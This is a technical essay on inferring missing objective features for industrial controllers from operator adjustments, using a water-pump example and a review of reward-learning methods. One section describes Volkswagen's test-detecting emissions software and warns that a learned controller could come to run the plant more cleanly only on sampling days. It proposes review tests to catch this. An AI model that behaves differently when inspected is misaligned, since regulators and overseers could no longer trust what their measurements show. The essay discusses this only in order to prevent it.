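Discoloured drinking water usually comes from fine particles that collect slowly inside pipes until an unusually high flow releases them. Boxall, Blokker and colleagues (2023) note in *Managing discolouration in drinking water distribution systems* that regulatory spot samples rarely catch these short events. A customer's call may therefore be the first evidence, but it comes only after the water has reached the tap and someone has noticed its colour.

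The time water takes to travel through a pipe is the pipe's volume divided by the flow. In a main 36 inches in diameter and 10 km long, the trip takes about 5.3 hours at 30 million litres a day and about 2.5 hours at 62 million. The lag between a pump's action and the resulting complaints therefore depends on the pump's speed, so a controller that uses one fixed lag will be wrong whenever the flow changes.

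*Operational management of trunk main discolouration risk* (Cook, Husband and Boxall, 2015) describes a case in which researchers used the lag to identify which main was responsible. In February 2013 a control valve failed in the north of England, and over one day the flow rose from 30 to 62 million litres per day. The water company received 760 complaints about discoloured water in three days, from 34 districts. Flow had increased in several mains, so the researchers used a model of how flow loosens deposits to estimate when each main could have released them.

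The model put the release from the main leaving one of the treatment works at the same time as the first complaints. Water from there took 4.5 hours to reach the callers, so the release came far too late to be the cause, though an engineer who ignored travel time would have seen a perfect match. The modelled release from the main with the failed valve came three hours after the first complaints. The third candidate, a 36-inch main, ended very close to the first callers, so its release would have reached them almost immediately. The researchers had no turbidity measurements to calibrate the model, and they adjusted the assumed strength of the deposits until the 36-inch main's timing fitted. Their result is a plausible reconstruction, not proof, but travel time gave them good grounds for doubting the other two mains.

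A wrong lag can reverse the apparent effect of a pump. Flow in most networks is high in the morning and low at night. If morning flow releases the deposits and an algorithm uses a lag that is 12 hours too long, it will match the complaints with the low flow of the night before. It will then attribute the brown water to slow pumping and speed the pump up.

Over months, though, slow pumping does contribute to discolouration. The 36-inch main had carried 69 million litres a day without trouble, but nine months at much lower flows then allowed deposits to build up that 62 million litres a day could release. Boxall and colleagues describe how changes in water treatment can also destabilise the material in the pipes, so that widespread discolouration starts months later.

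The operator who slows a pump because of brown water is therefore right to do so that day, but keeping it slow permanently would make the main more sensitive to the next increase in flow. The useful feature is how far the flow rises above the highest flow the main has carried regularly in recent weeks. Engineers can calculate this from existing flow records and limit it, so that the controller raises the flow in small steps. Cook and colleagues report that planned, gradual increases on another main with a known discolouration risk led to no complaints.

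### Why the number of calls makes a poor objective

A single pump produces too few complaints for engineers to skip the flow calculation and penalise complaints directly. The Drinking Water Inspectorate's *Drinking Water 2025* reports 0.42 complaints about brown, black or orange water per 1,000 people a year in England. At that rate, a pump that serves 10,000 people would account for about four complaints a year. If the operator slowed the pump and only two people complained the next year, that would be little evidence that slowing it had helped, because chance alone would produce two complaints or fewer in about one year in four, even if every complaint were independent.

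Groups of calls are more informative. In *Water quality event detection and customer complaint clustering analysis in distribution systems*, Mounce, Machell and Boxall (2012) studied three connected districts with about 6,200 properties and 223 complaints in a year. They treated a single call as weak evidence, because the cause is quite possibly the customer's own plumbing, and looked for several calls close together in time. About 75% of these clusters coincided with unusual readings from water-quality sensors. A cluster is therefore a good reason to investigate, but a few days without calls do not show that the water was clear.

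A lack of complaints also depends on who lives in the area. Tiedmann, Sela and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging water utility customer reporting for resilient operations and management*, mapped five years of customer reports to a utility in the southern United States that serves about a million people. Areas with many reports and areas with few differed significantly in several social characteristics. The researchers warn that a utility may assume there are no problems in places where people underreport them.

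If the objective penalised the number of calls, the controller could reduce the penalty by moving disturbances to districts where people rarely phone, even if nobody intended this. Managers also have a reason to focus on the number of complaints, because, as WRc's *The discolouration challenge* reports, the UK regulator attaches financial rewards and penalties to complaint targets. It is safer to have the controller limit the increases in flow that release deposits, and to let staff use complaints to check whether the limit works.

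A daily total of complaints is not detailed enough for that check. The Drinking Water Inspectorate now requires companies to report the time, location and district of each complaint, whether it is a repeat within 12 months, and whether it belongs to a known event. With those details, engineers can subtract the travel time for each district and avoid counting repeat complaints from one caller as separate evidence.

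### An inspection that needs a cool vessel

Operators have to cool a vessel before people can enter it for an inspection. This is a legitimate need with a known date, and a hard limit suits it well. If the vessel is at 180 °C, cools by 10 °C an hour and has to be at 40 °C by 6 a.m., the controller must begin cooling by 4 p.m. the day before. It can do this only if someone enters the date in advance.

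The limit should end when the people responsible confirm that everyone is out, not at a planned time. They also decide whether the vessel is safe to enter, because that depends on things the temperature loop doesn't measure, such as the air inside and whether a crew has isolated the pipes.

### An inspection that only measures

A regulator takes samples to learn how the plant normally runs. If operators run it more cleanly only during the visit, the samples won't represent normal operation.

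Lead sampling in the United States is a documented example. Residents leave a tap unused for at least six hours and then fill a bottle, so the sample contains water that has stood in the pipes. The results help show whether a utility needs to do more to control corrosion. Some sampling instructions told residents to flush the tap before the six hours began. Grevatt (2016), in *Clarification of Recommended Tap Sampling Procedures*, a memo from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), advised utilities to drop that step. Flushing removes water that has been in contact with a lead pipe for a long time, so it can lower the measured lead level.

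The memo also repeated earlier advice against removing or cleaning the aerator, the small screen at the end of a tap, before or during sampling. Lead particles can collect there, and removing the aerator can hide them. But the EPA generally recommends cleaning aerators regularly, and EPA (2006) says the aerator should be removed for a different set of samples, which utilities use to monitor the water's general chemistry. The same action can therefore be good maintenance, correct procedure or a source of misleading results, depending on when and why someone does it.

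Volkswagen's emissions software did something similar automatically. According to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the software detected when a diesel car was undergoing an emissions test and turned on the full emissions controls only during the test. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen designed its software to do this, but a learned controller could acquire the same behaviour without anyone designing it if operators ran the plant more cleanly on sampling days and the algorithm treated those days as examples of good operation.

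### Reviewing new features

Before engineers add a feature, a reviewer should ask whether the adjustment would still make sense if nobody were measuring anything. Cooling a vessel before an inspection would, because people have to enter it. In such cases the feature should represent the physical need, such as people inside the vessel, and not the word "inspection" or the date alone. Flushing a tap just before a lead test makes sense only because of the test, so an adjustment of that kind must not affect the objective.

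The supervisor who wants the pressure well inside its permitted range during a regulator's visit is a harder case. If the inspector will open hydrants and disturb the pressure, the wider margin is a real operating need, as it would be if the plant's own staff opened them. If the margin is only meant to make the readings look better, the controller should not learn it. A reviewer can't tell which reason applies from the pressure record, so someone has to ask the supervisor.

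Removing the inspection date from the controller's inputs is not enough, because other signals can reveal a visit, such as an open sampling valve, or the day of the week if the regulator always comes on a Tuesday. Reviewers can test for this by giving the controller the same plant conditions with and without these signals and comparing the settings it chooses. Any difference needs a physical explanation. An open sampling valve may slightly reduce the pressure, for example, but it does not justify a higher dose of a treatment chemical.

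An adjustment that the controller is not allowed to learn from still belongs in the record. As with any held adjustment, its start and end times let engineers keep the data from that period out of training. An auditor who finds that emissions were lower on sampling days can also use the record to check what the operators changed. Operators may give a false reason if the true one could get them into trouble. A neutral code such as "regulator on site" lets them record a fact without admitting wrongdoing, and engineers can compare it with the visitor log.

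The record can also reveal a problem with everyday operation. If supervisors ask for a wider pressure margin before every visit, they may think the usual one is too narrow. The engineers can then consider widening it permanently by changing the objective that applies all year.

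## Learning the missing feature from people and records

Once engineers have chosen a form for the missing concern, the controller needs a way to calculate it. Sometimes an engineer can write the formula, as with the number of motor starts or the rise in flow above its recent peak. A worn bearing is harder to define. An operator may recognise one from a mixture of sound, heat and vibration that nobody can put into a formula, even though sensors record some of these signs.

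Researchers have tried to learn a calculation for the missing feature from examples that people provide for the purpose, a language model's general knowledge, and records of past behaviour. Others argue naming the feature is unnecessary and train a network to score each state directly. Almost all the experiments use robots or simulations, so a plant would have to adapt any of these methods.

### Teaching a feature with traces

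Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2021) proposed Feature Expansive Reward Learning (FERL), a method for a robot whose situational confidence is low. Before learning from the correction, the robot prompts the person for feature traces, which are sequences of states that run from where the feature is strongly present to where it is absent. For example, to teach a robot arm to keep a cup away from a laptop, a person holds the arm above the laptop and moves it outwards until the distance feels safe, then repeats this in other directions and from other heights.

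A trace isolates one feature, whereas a demonstration of the whole task mixes all the features with the trade-offs between them. In *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022) do not ask people to give each state a number instead, because the robot would need a very large set of numbers and people are unreliable at quantifying their preferences. A trace only requires them to move in the right direction.

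A neural network φ learns to give each state a feature value. The researchers model the probability that state s has a higher value than state s′ as

P(s > s′) = exp φ(s) / (exp φ(s) + exp φ(s′))

and train the network to minimise the loss

L = −Σ ln P(s > s′) − λ Σ [ ln P(s > s′) + ln P(s′ > s) ]

The first sum covers every pair of states within a trace, where s is the earlier state, so it rewards values that fall along the trace. The second sum favours equal values for the starting states of different traces, and likewise for their final states. Without it, one trace could fall from 0.9 to 0.5 and another from 0.4 to 0.1, even if both began with equally worn bearings. The constant λ sets the balance between the two sums.

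For a trace of only three states, the first sum works out as follows:

| Feature values along the trace | Loss from the three pairs |
|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 | 1.40 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 2.08 |
| 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 | 3.00 |

Longer traces provide many more comparisons. A trace of 40 states contains 780 pairs, so ten such traces give 7,800, plus 90 comparisons between starts and ends. This is why a few traces can train a network. But the pairs are far from independent, and the network learns little about one side of a laptop from ten traces that all pass the other side.

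After training, the robot adds φ to its objective with a weight of zero. It then returns to the correction that its old features could not explain, updates the weights and plans a new motion. For this update, Bobu and colleagues use the selective rule, which changes only the weight of the feature whose value changed most during the correction. They expect this to be the new feature.

On pump A, that expectation can fail. Suppose the network learns the bearing's condition h, from 0 for a sound bearing to 1 for a badly worn one, and the cost of wear is v h u². If h is 0.8, slowing the pump from 0.90 to 0.75 reduces h u² by 0.198 and the energy feature u² by 0.2475. Because the energy feature changes more, the selective rule would raise the energy weight again, even though the list now includes the right feature. Engineers can avoid this by keeping the energy weight at 1/9, which months of running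 at 0.90 support, and fitting only v. The operator's choice of 0.75 then gives v = (2/9)/0.8, or about 0.28.

### How well people could teach with traces

Bobu and colleagues tested FERL on six features of a robot arm's motion, using traces given by someone who knew the method. The network's input was 27 numbers for the positions of the arm's joints and nearby objects, except when the feature was keeping a cup upright, where the input was the arm's orientation. The researchers compared each learned feature with the true one in 10,000 states, many of them far from any trace. Distance from the table and distance from the laptop needed only four traces each. After ten traces, the network had learned only the general shape of a more complicated feature, which penalised being above either of two objects and, to a lesser extent, passing between them.

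The researchers also compared FERL with a method that learns a reward from raw states. That method trained a network on demonstrations of the whole task, using the maximum-entropy form. The researchers also gave it the known features and more data points, and chose its demonstrations to be as informative as possible. FERL's reward was still closer to the true one at every amount of data up to ten traces or demonstrations (F(1,595) = 335.5, p < 0.0001). FERL's error fell steadily as data increased, while the other method's did not. FERL's motions also scored better when the arm planned between 100 new pairs of start and goal positions.

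Twelve people who were new to the method then taught three features in a simulator, using ten traces for each. Their features had much smaller errors than untrained networks. The difference between novices and experts was not significant (p = 0.0964), but the researchers warn that this does not mean the two are equally good, and they expect novices to lose some quality. Rewards built on the novices' features still beat the raw-state method, even though that method had expert demonstrations on the real arm. Several participants said they knew which trace they wanted to give but found it frustrating to drag the arm with a mouse.

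All twelve participants had a technical background, and the researchers told them which feature to teach. An operator who has just capped a pump has to identify the concern as well as teach it. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether people can do both, and that some concerns, such as comfort, may be too abstract for people to know how to teach.

The 2022 paper adds a harder task, in which the robot starts with no features and people teach all of them before giving demonstrations. FERL usually beat raw-state learning, but the results were less clear when novices taught the features in simulation.

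### Finding traces in a plant's history

A plant's database may already contain traces that nobody could record on purpose, because doing so would mean running a pump into bearing failure. If a bearing wore out over eight months before a crew replaced it, the record of those months, read backwards, is a trace from a worn bearing to a sound one. Engineers can use maintenance logs to find these periods. A site with 30 similar pumps whose bearings last five years on average would collect about six such records a year, which might be enough to learn a simple feature.

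In these records, anything else that drifted over the same eight months also falls along the reversed trace, a problem that a person moving a robot arm can partly avoid. If the bearing wore out between January and August, outdoor temperature would explain most of the ordering as well as vibration does. Bobu and colleagues had a similar problem in the laboratory, where correlations among the inputs made it surprisingly difficult to train on positions and orientations together, so they used one or the other. A plant needs episodes that began in different seasons, with readings taken at similar speeds, and engineers should leave out inputs that have no plausible connection to wear.

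An operator can also rank past hours by how much of the feature they show. The loss requires only pairs of states and a judgement of which has more of it, so the pairs do not have to come from one continuous movement. An operator who listens to ten recordings of a pump and sorts them from worst to best provides 45 pairs. Ranking also works for a concern that comes and goes irregularly. The plant must have recorded whatever the operator is judging, because the sound of a bearing, for example, cannot be reconstructed from flow and pressure alone.

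Simulators are another option, which Bobu and colleagues suggest for larger systems. An operator could teach the feature behind brown-water complaints by moving a simulated water network from a sudden surge to a gentle increase in flow. However, the simulator must already model the concern. One that models only flow and energy could not produce a trace for bearing wear.

Traces from any source determine the order of states much better than the distances between them. Suppose a third pump's bearing has h = 0.4, half the value on pump A. With v = 0.28, the controller would run that pump at 0.82. If the network had learned h² instead, the states in every trace would stay in the same order, and the cap on pump A would still fit after v was adjusted, but the third pump would run at 0.86. Some spacings give a lower loss than others, but not because they match the cost of wear.

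FERL lets people rate where a trace starts and ends as a percentage of the feature's full range, which helps set the scale. A maintenance crew could provide similar ratings when inspecting the bearings it removes. A second adjustment, on a pump with moderate wear, would be even better because it would show how much the operator thinks moderate wear matters.

The method handles two kinds of concern poorly. FERL's network takes one state at a time as input, so it cannot learn a running total unless engineers add that total to the state. The researchers concede that sharp limits are also cumbersome to teach with traces. If a vessel has to be cool before people enter it, for example, an engineer should write that limit directly.

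### Asking a language model for the feature

FERL takes a person's time for every new feature. Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations*, replace the person with a language model at this stage. Their method, ALGAE, works in a loop:

1. Calculate the best behaviour under the current objective.
2. Show the language model this behaviour next to a person's demonstration, with a description of the task and the features already in use. Ask it for the one new feature that best explains the difference.
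3. Ask the model to write code that calculates the feature from the recorded data.
4. Add the feature, refit all the weights to the demonstrations by maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, and calculate the best behaviour again.
5. If it is still too far from the demonstration, go back to step 2.

The comparison in step 2 focuses the model on what the controller gets wrong. To measure how much this helps, the researchers also asked a model for all the relevant features at once, without showing it a demonstration. In another version, they asked it for the weights too. A further method learned directly from raw states. The researchers used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, throughout.

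In three small grid worlds, such as one where an agent has to avoid lava, ALGAE scored between 0.99 and 1.00 on a scale where 1 is the best possible behaviour. The simulated robot arm was harder. The table gives the average scores after the researchers moved the arm's goal:

| Missing feature | ALGAE | Raw states | Model lists features | Model also sets weights | Random motion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
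| Distance from laptop | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| Height above table | 0.68 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| Cup orientation | 0.73 | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.36 |
| Distance from person | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.38 |

ALGAE did clearly better than the alternatives on the laptop task. For distance from a person, it did no better than a model that set the weights itself, although Peng and colleagues write that it outperformed the alternatives on all features. The scores are averages over three runs, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

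When the language model had no demonstration to explain, it tended to list many irrelevant features, such as the robot's position relative to every object in the room. This hurt performance more in tests with Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm, in cluttered real rooms. In those tests, ALGAE learned from three demonstrations per task, and its lead over the model that set its own weights was larger than in simulation. In tests with two features removed, ALGAE also found both, one after the other.

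The validation step is the weakest part for a plant. The researchers decided when to stop by measuring the distance between the two behaviours in terms of the true features, and a plant does not have those. Peng and colleagues say a person would ideally judge whether the robot is doing the right thing. On pump A, an operator would have to review each proposed speed and the reason for it.

Even a perfect match with the operator's behaviour would not show that the language model had found the right feature. With the right weight, any feature that rises with speed can cancel the saving of 0.33 per unit of speed at 0.75. If the model proposes discharge pressure, written as u², a weight of 0.222 makes 0.75 the best speed. If it proposes mechanical load, written as u³, a weight of 0.198 does the same. An engineer would find either feature believable, but neither has anything to do with the bearing's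 condition. Both would also slow pump B, whose pressure and load are the same at any given speed.

ALGAE's prompts make such guesses more likely. They instruct the model to choose the most likely explanation if there are several, and to name something that code can calculate from the positions of the robot and objects. The model cannot answer that the reason is missing from the data, which is the correct answer when an operator slows a pump for an inspection. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that ALGAE works only if the language model's expectations match what the person wants. A newer model may have learned more about bearings and write better code, but it still has to guess any reason missing from the records.

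A plant could change the prompt to ask for several candidates, the measurement that would tell them apart, and the answer "not in the recorded data" if nothing fits. It could also supply the operator's comment and the maintenance log, which contain clues that flow and pressure do not. The code then needs the same review as any other change to the controller, because a mistake in units can produce a feature with the right name but the wrong values. Used this way, the model gives the engineer better questions to ask the operator, which speeds up their conversation.

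### Building features and limits from records alone

Some methods search for a feature without traces or a language model. Levine and colleagues published one for inverse reinforcement learning in 2010. As Bobu and colleagues describe it, the method starts with simple features that take whole-number values and joins them with "and" until the combination explains the demonstrations. In a plant, it might find that operators slow a pump when its bearing temperature is in the top band and its flow is above average.

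An engineer can read and check such a rule. But the method does not suit continuous measurements, so someone has to divide each one into bands first. It also needs a good set of simple starting features that can be combined to express the true objective. Bobu and colleagues say a 2007 method that builds regression trees can handle continuous objectives, but it still needs well-chosen starting features and does much worse than newer methods when the demonstrations come from non-experts.

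If a plant records many signals but its operators make few adjustments, the search would also find rules that fit by accident. Suppose engineers have 200 unrelated yes-or-no conditions, each true half of the time, and ten decisions, five of which were caps. There are 19,900 ways to join two conditions with "and". On average, between four and five of these combinations would, by chance, be true for all five caps and false for the other five decisions. The search would return them along with the right answer, if the candidates include it.

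Constraint inference, which Scobee and Sastry applied to inverse reinforcement learning in 2020, is a way to find a missing constraint instead of a missing term in the objective. The analyst assumes that the known objective is correct and that the person was optimising it within some unknown constraint, then looks for the constraint that makes the observed behaviour most probable. The main evidence is the absence of actions that would have scored better on the known objective, because a person who repeatedly passes up such actions may not have been free to choose them.

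For example, operators chose speeds of 0.74, 0.75 and 0.76 on pump A. With an energy weight of 1/9 and β set to 200, the exponential model from earlier predicts speeds close to 0.90 and assigns a probability of only about 0.16% to speeds of 0.76 or less. Adding a limit of 0.76 puts all the probability at or below 0.76, which makes each of the three choices about 620 times as likely. This is strong evidence for a limit. Operators ran pump B at up to 0.91, so it has no such limit.

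This calculation also shows why the hold on learning matters. If the algorithm had already raised the energy weight to 1/3, the model would expect a speed of 0.75 even without a limit. Adding a limit of 0.76 would then make each choice only 1.7 times as likely, so the wrong weight would have removed nearly all the evidence for the limit.

The inferred limit is also biased toward being too strict. Any limit between 0.76 and the true one is consistent with the data, but the tightest makes the recorded decisions most probable, so the estimate is always the highest speed on record. With only three decisions, that may be stricter than the operator intended. The rule "pump A, no faster than 0.76" also describes the operator's behaviour without explaining it. An engineer still has to find out that the bearing is the reason before anyone can decide when to lift the limit.

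### What a latent context leaves unnamed

The multi-task method by Lin and colleagues searches for a hidden condition instead of a feature. An inference network reads a whole sequence of states and actions and assigns it a context z. The reward and the control rule both take z as an extra input, so the same plant state can call for different actions in different contexts. To stop the algorithm from ignoring z, the researchers reward a high value of

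I(z; τ) = H(z) − H(z | τ)

where τ is the sequence and H measures uncertainty. The difference is the amount of information that the sequence carries about the context.

In each experiment, the researchers mixed 2,112 sequences from two operating modes and removed the labels. The bioreactor's modes differed in a reaction parameter that the controller could not observe. The stirred-tank reactor's modes differed in the target temperature, which rose from 88 to 90 °C in one and fell from 88 to 86 °C in the other. The trained controllers behaved differently in the two modes, much as the expert did, although a small temperature error remained in the stirred-tank reactor when the method learned from another reinforcement-learning controller. The method also learned from an ordinary controller that responds to the present and accumulated error, a harder test because such a controller works so differently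 from a reinforcement-learning one. The sequences came from a simulation, although the researchers call them historical data.

The reactor experiment is weaker evidence for finding hidden reasons than it first appears. The researchers describe the target temperature as unknown to the agent, but the agent's inputs include the current temperature and the difference between the target and the current temperature, which add up to the target. A network could therefore have computed the mode from these inputs without an inferred context. The bioreactor is the better test, but its hidden parameter changed how the process responded, so, unlike an inspection date, it left traces in the data.

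A latent context cannot separate reasons that lead to the same clamp. Suppose that a quarter of pump A's days are ordinary, and that a worn bearing, customer complaints and an inspection each account for another quarter. By the information formula, telling all four apart takes 2 bits. If the records differ only in the cap, the sequence shows only whether the pump was slow, which provides 0.81 bits and leaves 1.19 missing.

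The slow days would therefore share one label with no name, no end date and no list of affected equipment. The label can still save engineers time, because they can check the dates it covers against the maintenance log, the complaints database and the visitor log to see which ones match. If several logs match, the label has merged several reasons, and the engineers should split it before naming it. A controller should not act on the label until they have done this.

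### Learning the objective without named features

*Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Mehta and Losey, 2022) questions whether a robot needs named features. Mehta and Losey argue that designers cannot foresee every task, and that a robot should not have to force people's input into a list of features that does not fit. Their method trains three neural networks to score states directly and averages their scores. A person can teach the robot by demonstrating the whole task, correcting part of a motion or ranking several motions.

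The method generates slightly distorted versions of every demonstration or correction and trains the networks to score the person's version higher. It also trains them to score a correction above the motion that the person corrected. If the person ranks motions, the networks learn to rank them in the same order.

The researchers compared this method with FERL and with an older one that assumes a complete list of features. Ten simulated people taught a real robot arm three tasks, each through one demonstration and 19 corrections. The table shows how far the final motion of the direct method fell short of the ideal, relative to the others:

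| Task | All features known | One feature missing | No features known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay close to the table | No clear difference | Better than FERL, no clear difference from the fixed list | Better than both |
| Avoid the laptop | Worse than FERL, no clear difference from the fixed list | Better than both | Better than both |
| Keep the cup upright | Worse than both | Better than both | Better than both |

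FERL lost even though it also received ten feature traces for each missing feature, which did not count towards the 20 interactions. This result seriously challenges the claim that people should teach features separately.

In a second experiment, 500 simulated people each gave one demonstration and then chose between pairs of motions ten times. A method with all three relevant features did better than the direct method, which started with none. When the researchers removed one of the features, the first method got worse as it received more answers, because it misattributed them to the remaining two features, and it ended up behind the direct method.

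These results conflict with FERL's comparison, in which learning from raw states did clearly worse. This is partly because the studies compared different methods. The method FERL was tested against learned only from demonstrations, whereas Mehta and Losey's also uses corrections and compares each input with close alternatives. The tests also differed. Bobu and colleagues measured the learned reward across the arm's whole reach and in new tasks, while Mehta and Losey measured the final motion on the task that the simulated person had been teaching. A reward that is good enough for one task can be wrong for another, which is the risk when a plant applies what was learned on pump A to pump B. Each team also found that its own method performed better, so an independent comparison on the same tasks would be valuable.

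The strongest reply to Mehta and Losey is that the choice of inputs limits which rewards a robot can learn, however flexible the model that combines them, as Bobu and colleagues point out. When Mehta and Losey removed the laptop feature, their robot's state still included the positions of objects, from which a network can calculate the distance to the laptop. Without the laptop's position, the network could not have learned to avoid the laptop. Similarly, direct learning on a plant can discover how recorded vibration and temperature together indicate wear, but it cannot discover an inspection that nobody recorded.

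An operator's adjustment, such as a cap of 0.75, also contains less information than a correction to a robot arm's motion, because it is a single number rather than many positions along a path. Direct learning would treat 0.75 as better than both 0.74 and 0.76, when the operator may simply have picked a round number. It would also need many more adjustments than most plants have to identify which of hundreds of signals mattered.

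Mehta and Losey's method also accepts known features as inputs, so engineers can combine the two approaches. They could keep energy, service and wear as named terms and train a network offline on all the recorded signals, using it to help find concerns but not to control the pumps. If the network predicts slowdowns that the named terms miss, the engineers can look for the signals responsible and ask the operators about them.

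Named terms are also easier to correct. After a repair, a technician can reset h to zero, but a network that scores states directly has no such term to reset. The network may respond correctly if the vibration falls, but if it has learned to associate the slow speed with pump A itself, engineers would have to retrain it.

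## Ruling out rival explanations before the controller uses the new feature

A wear term that reproduces the cap on pump A may still be wrong, because the wrong energy weight reproduced it just as well. The operator may have been thinking as much about an inspection as about the bearing, or a network trained to recognise wear may have learned to recognise the time of year instead. Before the controller uses the feature, engineers need to find a situation in which the wear explanation and its rivals imply different speeds.

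### One record that separates energy from wear

With the wear cost v u² from the earlier comparison of forms, a pump's best speed is

u = 1/(1 + w + v z)

where z is the wear flag (b in that comparison), which is 1 while the bearing is worn and 0 otherwise.

Every record from pump A under the cap has z = 1 and a speed of 0.75, so every record gives the same equation, w + v = 1/3. All the rows in this table fit those records perfectly:

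| Energy weight w | Wear weight v | Best speed, worn bearing | Best speed, sound bearing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 2/9 | 1/9 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| 1/9 | 2/9 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 0.75 | 1.00 |

A single record of 0.90 with z = 0 rules out every row except the third, where w = 1/9 and v = 2/9. The record could come from pump A before the bearing wore out or from pump B today, as long as an operator chose the speed. If the operator rounded to the nearest 0.05, the preferred speed could be anywhere from 0.875 to 0.925, which puts v between 0.19 and 0.25. That range is narrow enough to rule out the other three rows.

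This calculation assumes that the bearing is the only relevant difference between the two records.

### An inspection on day 30 and a new bearing on day 20

Suppose the operator caps pump A on day 1, when the bearing is already worn and a regulator has just announced a visit for day 30. A crew replaces the bearing on day 20. Let q be 1 until the visit is over and 0 afterward, and let s be the weight the operator gives to running slowly for the inspection. The best speed becomes 1/(1 + w + vz + sq).

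| Period | z | q | What the operator's speed determines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cap | 0 | 0 | w = 1/9 |
| Day 1 to day 20 | 1 | 1 | w + v + s = 1/3 |
| Day 21 to day 30 | 0 | 1 | w + s |

Together, the first two rows determine only that v + s = 2/9. The pump's speed in the ten days after the repair lets us find each weight. If the operator lets the pump run at 0.90, s is zero and the bearing was the only reason for the lower speed. If the operator keeps it at 0.75, v is zero and the inspection was the only reason. A speed of 0.82 would mean both weights are about 0.11, so the operator cared about both the bearing and the inspection.

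The first 20 days of decisions don't favour wear or the inspection as the reason, because both explanations predict 0.75 on each day. A single later decision can distinguish them. In the exponential model with β set to 200, a choice of 0.90 on day 21 is about 370 times as likely if the reason was wear as if it was the inspection.

If the crew had replaced the bearing on the day of the visit, both flags would have changed together. The records would then contain only the first two rows of the table, and every way of dividing 2/9 between v and s would fit them equally well. More readings from the same 30 days would only repeat an equation the engineers already had. Different starting dates would still separate the two reasons. For example, if the bearing had been noisy for a week before the regulator announced the visit, the operator's speed in that week would show the effect of the noisy bearing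 alone.

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this problem experimental unidentifiability, in which the behaviour observed in one environment is optimal under two different rewards. They distinguish it from harmless ambiguities, such as a reward's units. They prove that a learner who can choose any environment needs only a small number of them to remove experimental unidentifiability. A plant offers far less choice of environment, but they also show that when only certain environments are available, picking the most informative one at each step is close to the best strategy.

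*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) proves that if people with the same reward act in two sufficiently different environments, either the reward is determined up to a constant or no reward fits both sets of behaviour. On a plant, the second outcome would occur if the operator still held pump A at 0.80 after day 30, with a new bearing and no visit ahead. That would require w to be 1/4, which contradicts the 1/9 from before the cap. No weights would fit both periods, so something other than energy, service, wear and the inspection must have affected the operator's choice.

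Engineers can check in advance whether a set of records could separate the reasons. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a test based on the rank of a matrix, which is the number of independent equations in it, and extends the test to rewards that are weighted sums of known features. In the pump example, there are three unknown weights, and the three periods provide three independent equations. Without the days between the repair and the visit, there are only two equations. The test assumes that the person wants the same thing in every environment, so a jump in the electricity price on day 20 would invalidate the comparison.

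### Finding natural breaks in the record

In the days between the repair and the visit, one possible reason for the adjustment has ended while the other continues. Engineers can find other such periods in a plant's history by comparing its maintenance log with its calendar of visits. A postponed inspection or a repair finished early is especially useful, because the operator's reasons then change at different times.

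Other equipment can separate the effects of the bearing and the inspection without any waiting. If the inspection covers the whole site, pump B has had a sound bearing and a visit ahead since day 1. An operator who deliberately sets pump B at 0.90 during those days gives the same information as one who raises pump A to 0.90 on day 21. But if the regulator is interested only in pump A, pump B's speed gives no information about the inspection.

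An operator may forget to remove a cap after the repair, so a cap that stays in force is weaker evidence than one the operator removes. The software should prompt the operator on day 20 to say whether the cap is still needed, and the engineers should count the answer as the decision, rather than the ten days of unchanged speed. The operator may also run a new bearing gently at first, so it helps to ask again a few days later.

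Planned shutdowns make poor breaks because many things change at once. In one week, a crew may replace the bearing, realign the motor and clean the pipework while managers revise the production plan. If the operator then runs pump A faster, any of these changes could be the reason.

### Editing the scene while the robot's motion stays the same

When no natural break is available, people can create one by changing a single part of the situation. FERRET, a method developed by Ngui and colleagues, applies this idea to robots. Dragging a robot arm changes several features at once, so the robot instead repeats exactly the same motion while the person moves nearby objects until the motion is acceptable. Because the motion stays the same, only the moved object can explain the edit.

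FERRET extends the feature traces described earlier to sequences in which an object moves instead of the arm. It introduces an extended-reality system for recording them, where a person can place a virtual robot in bad positions without damaging anything. It also compares the original trace-learning network, FERL, with three new ones. One of these, a relational model, receives hand-coded measurements of the gripper's position relative to each object, along with the object's type and attributes, such as whether it is fragile. The other two are graph models, which must learn the relations between objects.

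The researchers tested the networks in three situations, repeating each test with five random seeds:

| What the robot should learn | Traces made by moving the robot | Traces made by moving objects |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid a laptop | All four networks learned it | Only the relational model learned it accurately |
| Avoid a laptop but not the cup beside it | None of the networks learned it | The relational model came close to the true feature |
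| Avoid a laptop only when carrying an open cup | The graph models did best at ignoring the laptop when the cup was closed | Not tested |

The second row is the robot version of a worn bearing and an inspection that end together. With the laptop and cup side by side, every network trained on the robot's movements learned to avoid the area around both. When the laptop was moved away from the cup, only the relational model made good use of the added information. The graph models learned to avoid too wide an area, and FERL did not connect the feature with the laptop at all. Better feedback therefore helps only if the network has suitable inputs.

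For the open cup, the researchers added "no preference" traces, in which the robot carried a closed cup and every position should receive the same value. In a plant, the hours when operators were content to run pumps with sound bearings at 0.90 provide similar information. Without those hours, an algorithm could learn that wear matters but not that the cap should not apply when the bearing is sound.

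The evidence for FERRET is still preliminary. The researchers made all the traces themselves and have not yet studied how other people would edit a scene. They also specified the objects' attributes by hand, so although an edit identifies the object that matters, someone still has to describe that object to the network.

### "With a new bearing, would you still cap the speed?"

An engineer can show the operator an ordinary hour from pump A's record, with the speed at 0.90, and ask the operator to imagine one fact changed at a time. Would the operator cap the speed if the bearing were new and the regulator's visit were still ahead? What if the bearing were still worn but the regulator had cancelled the visit?

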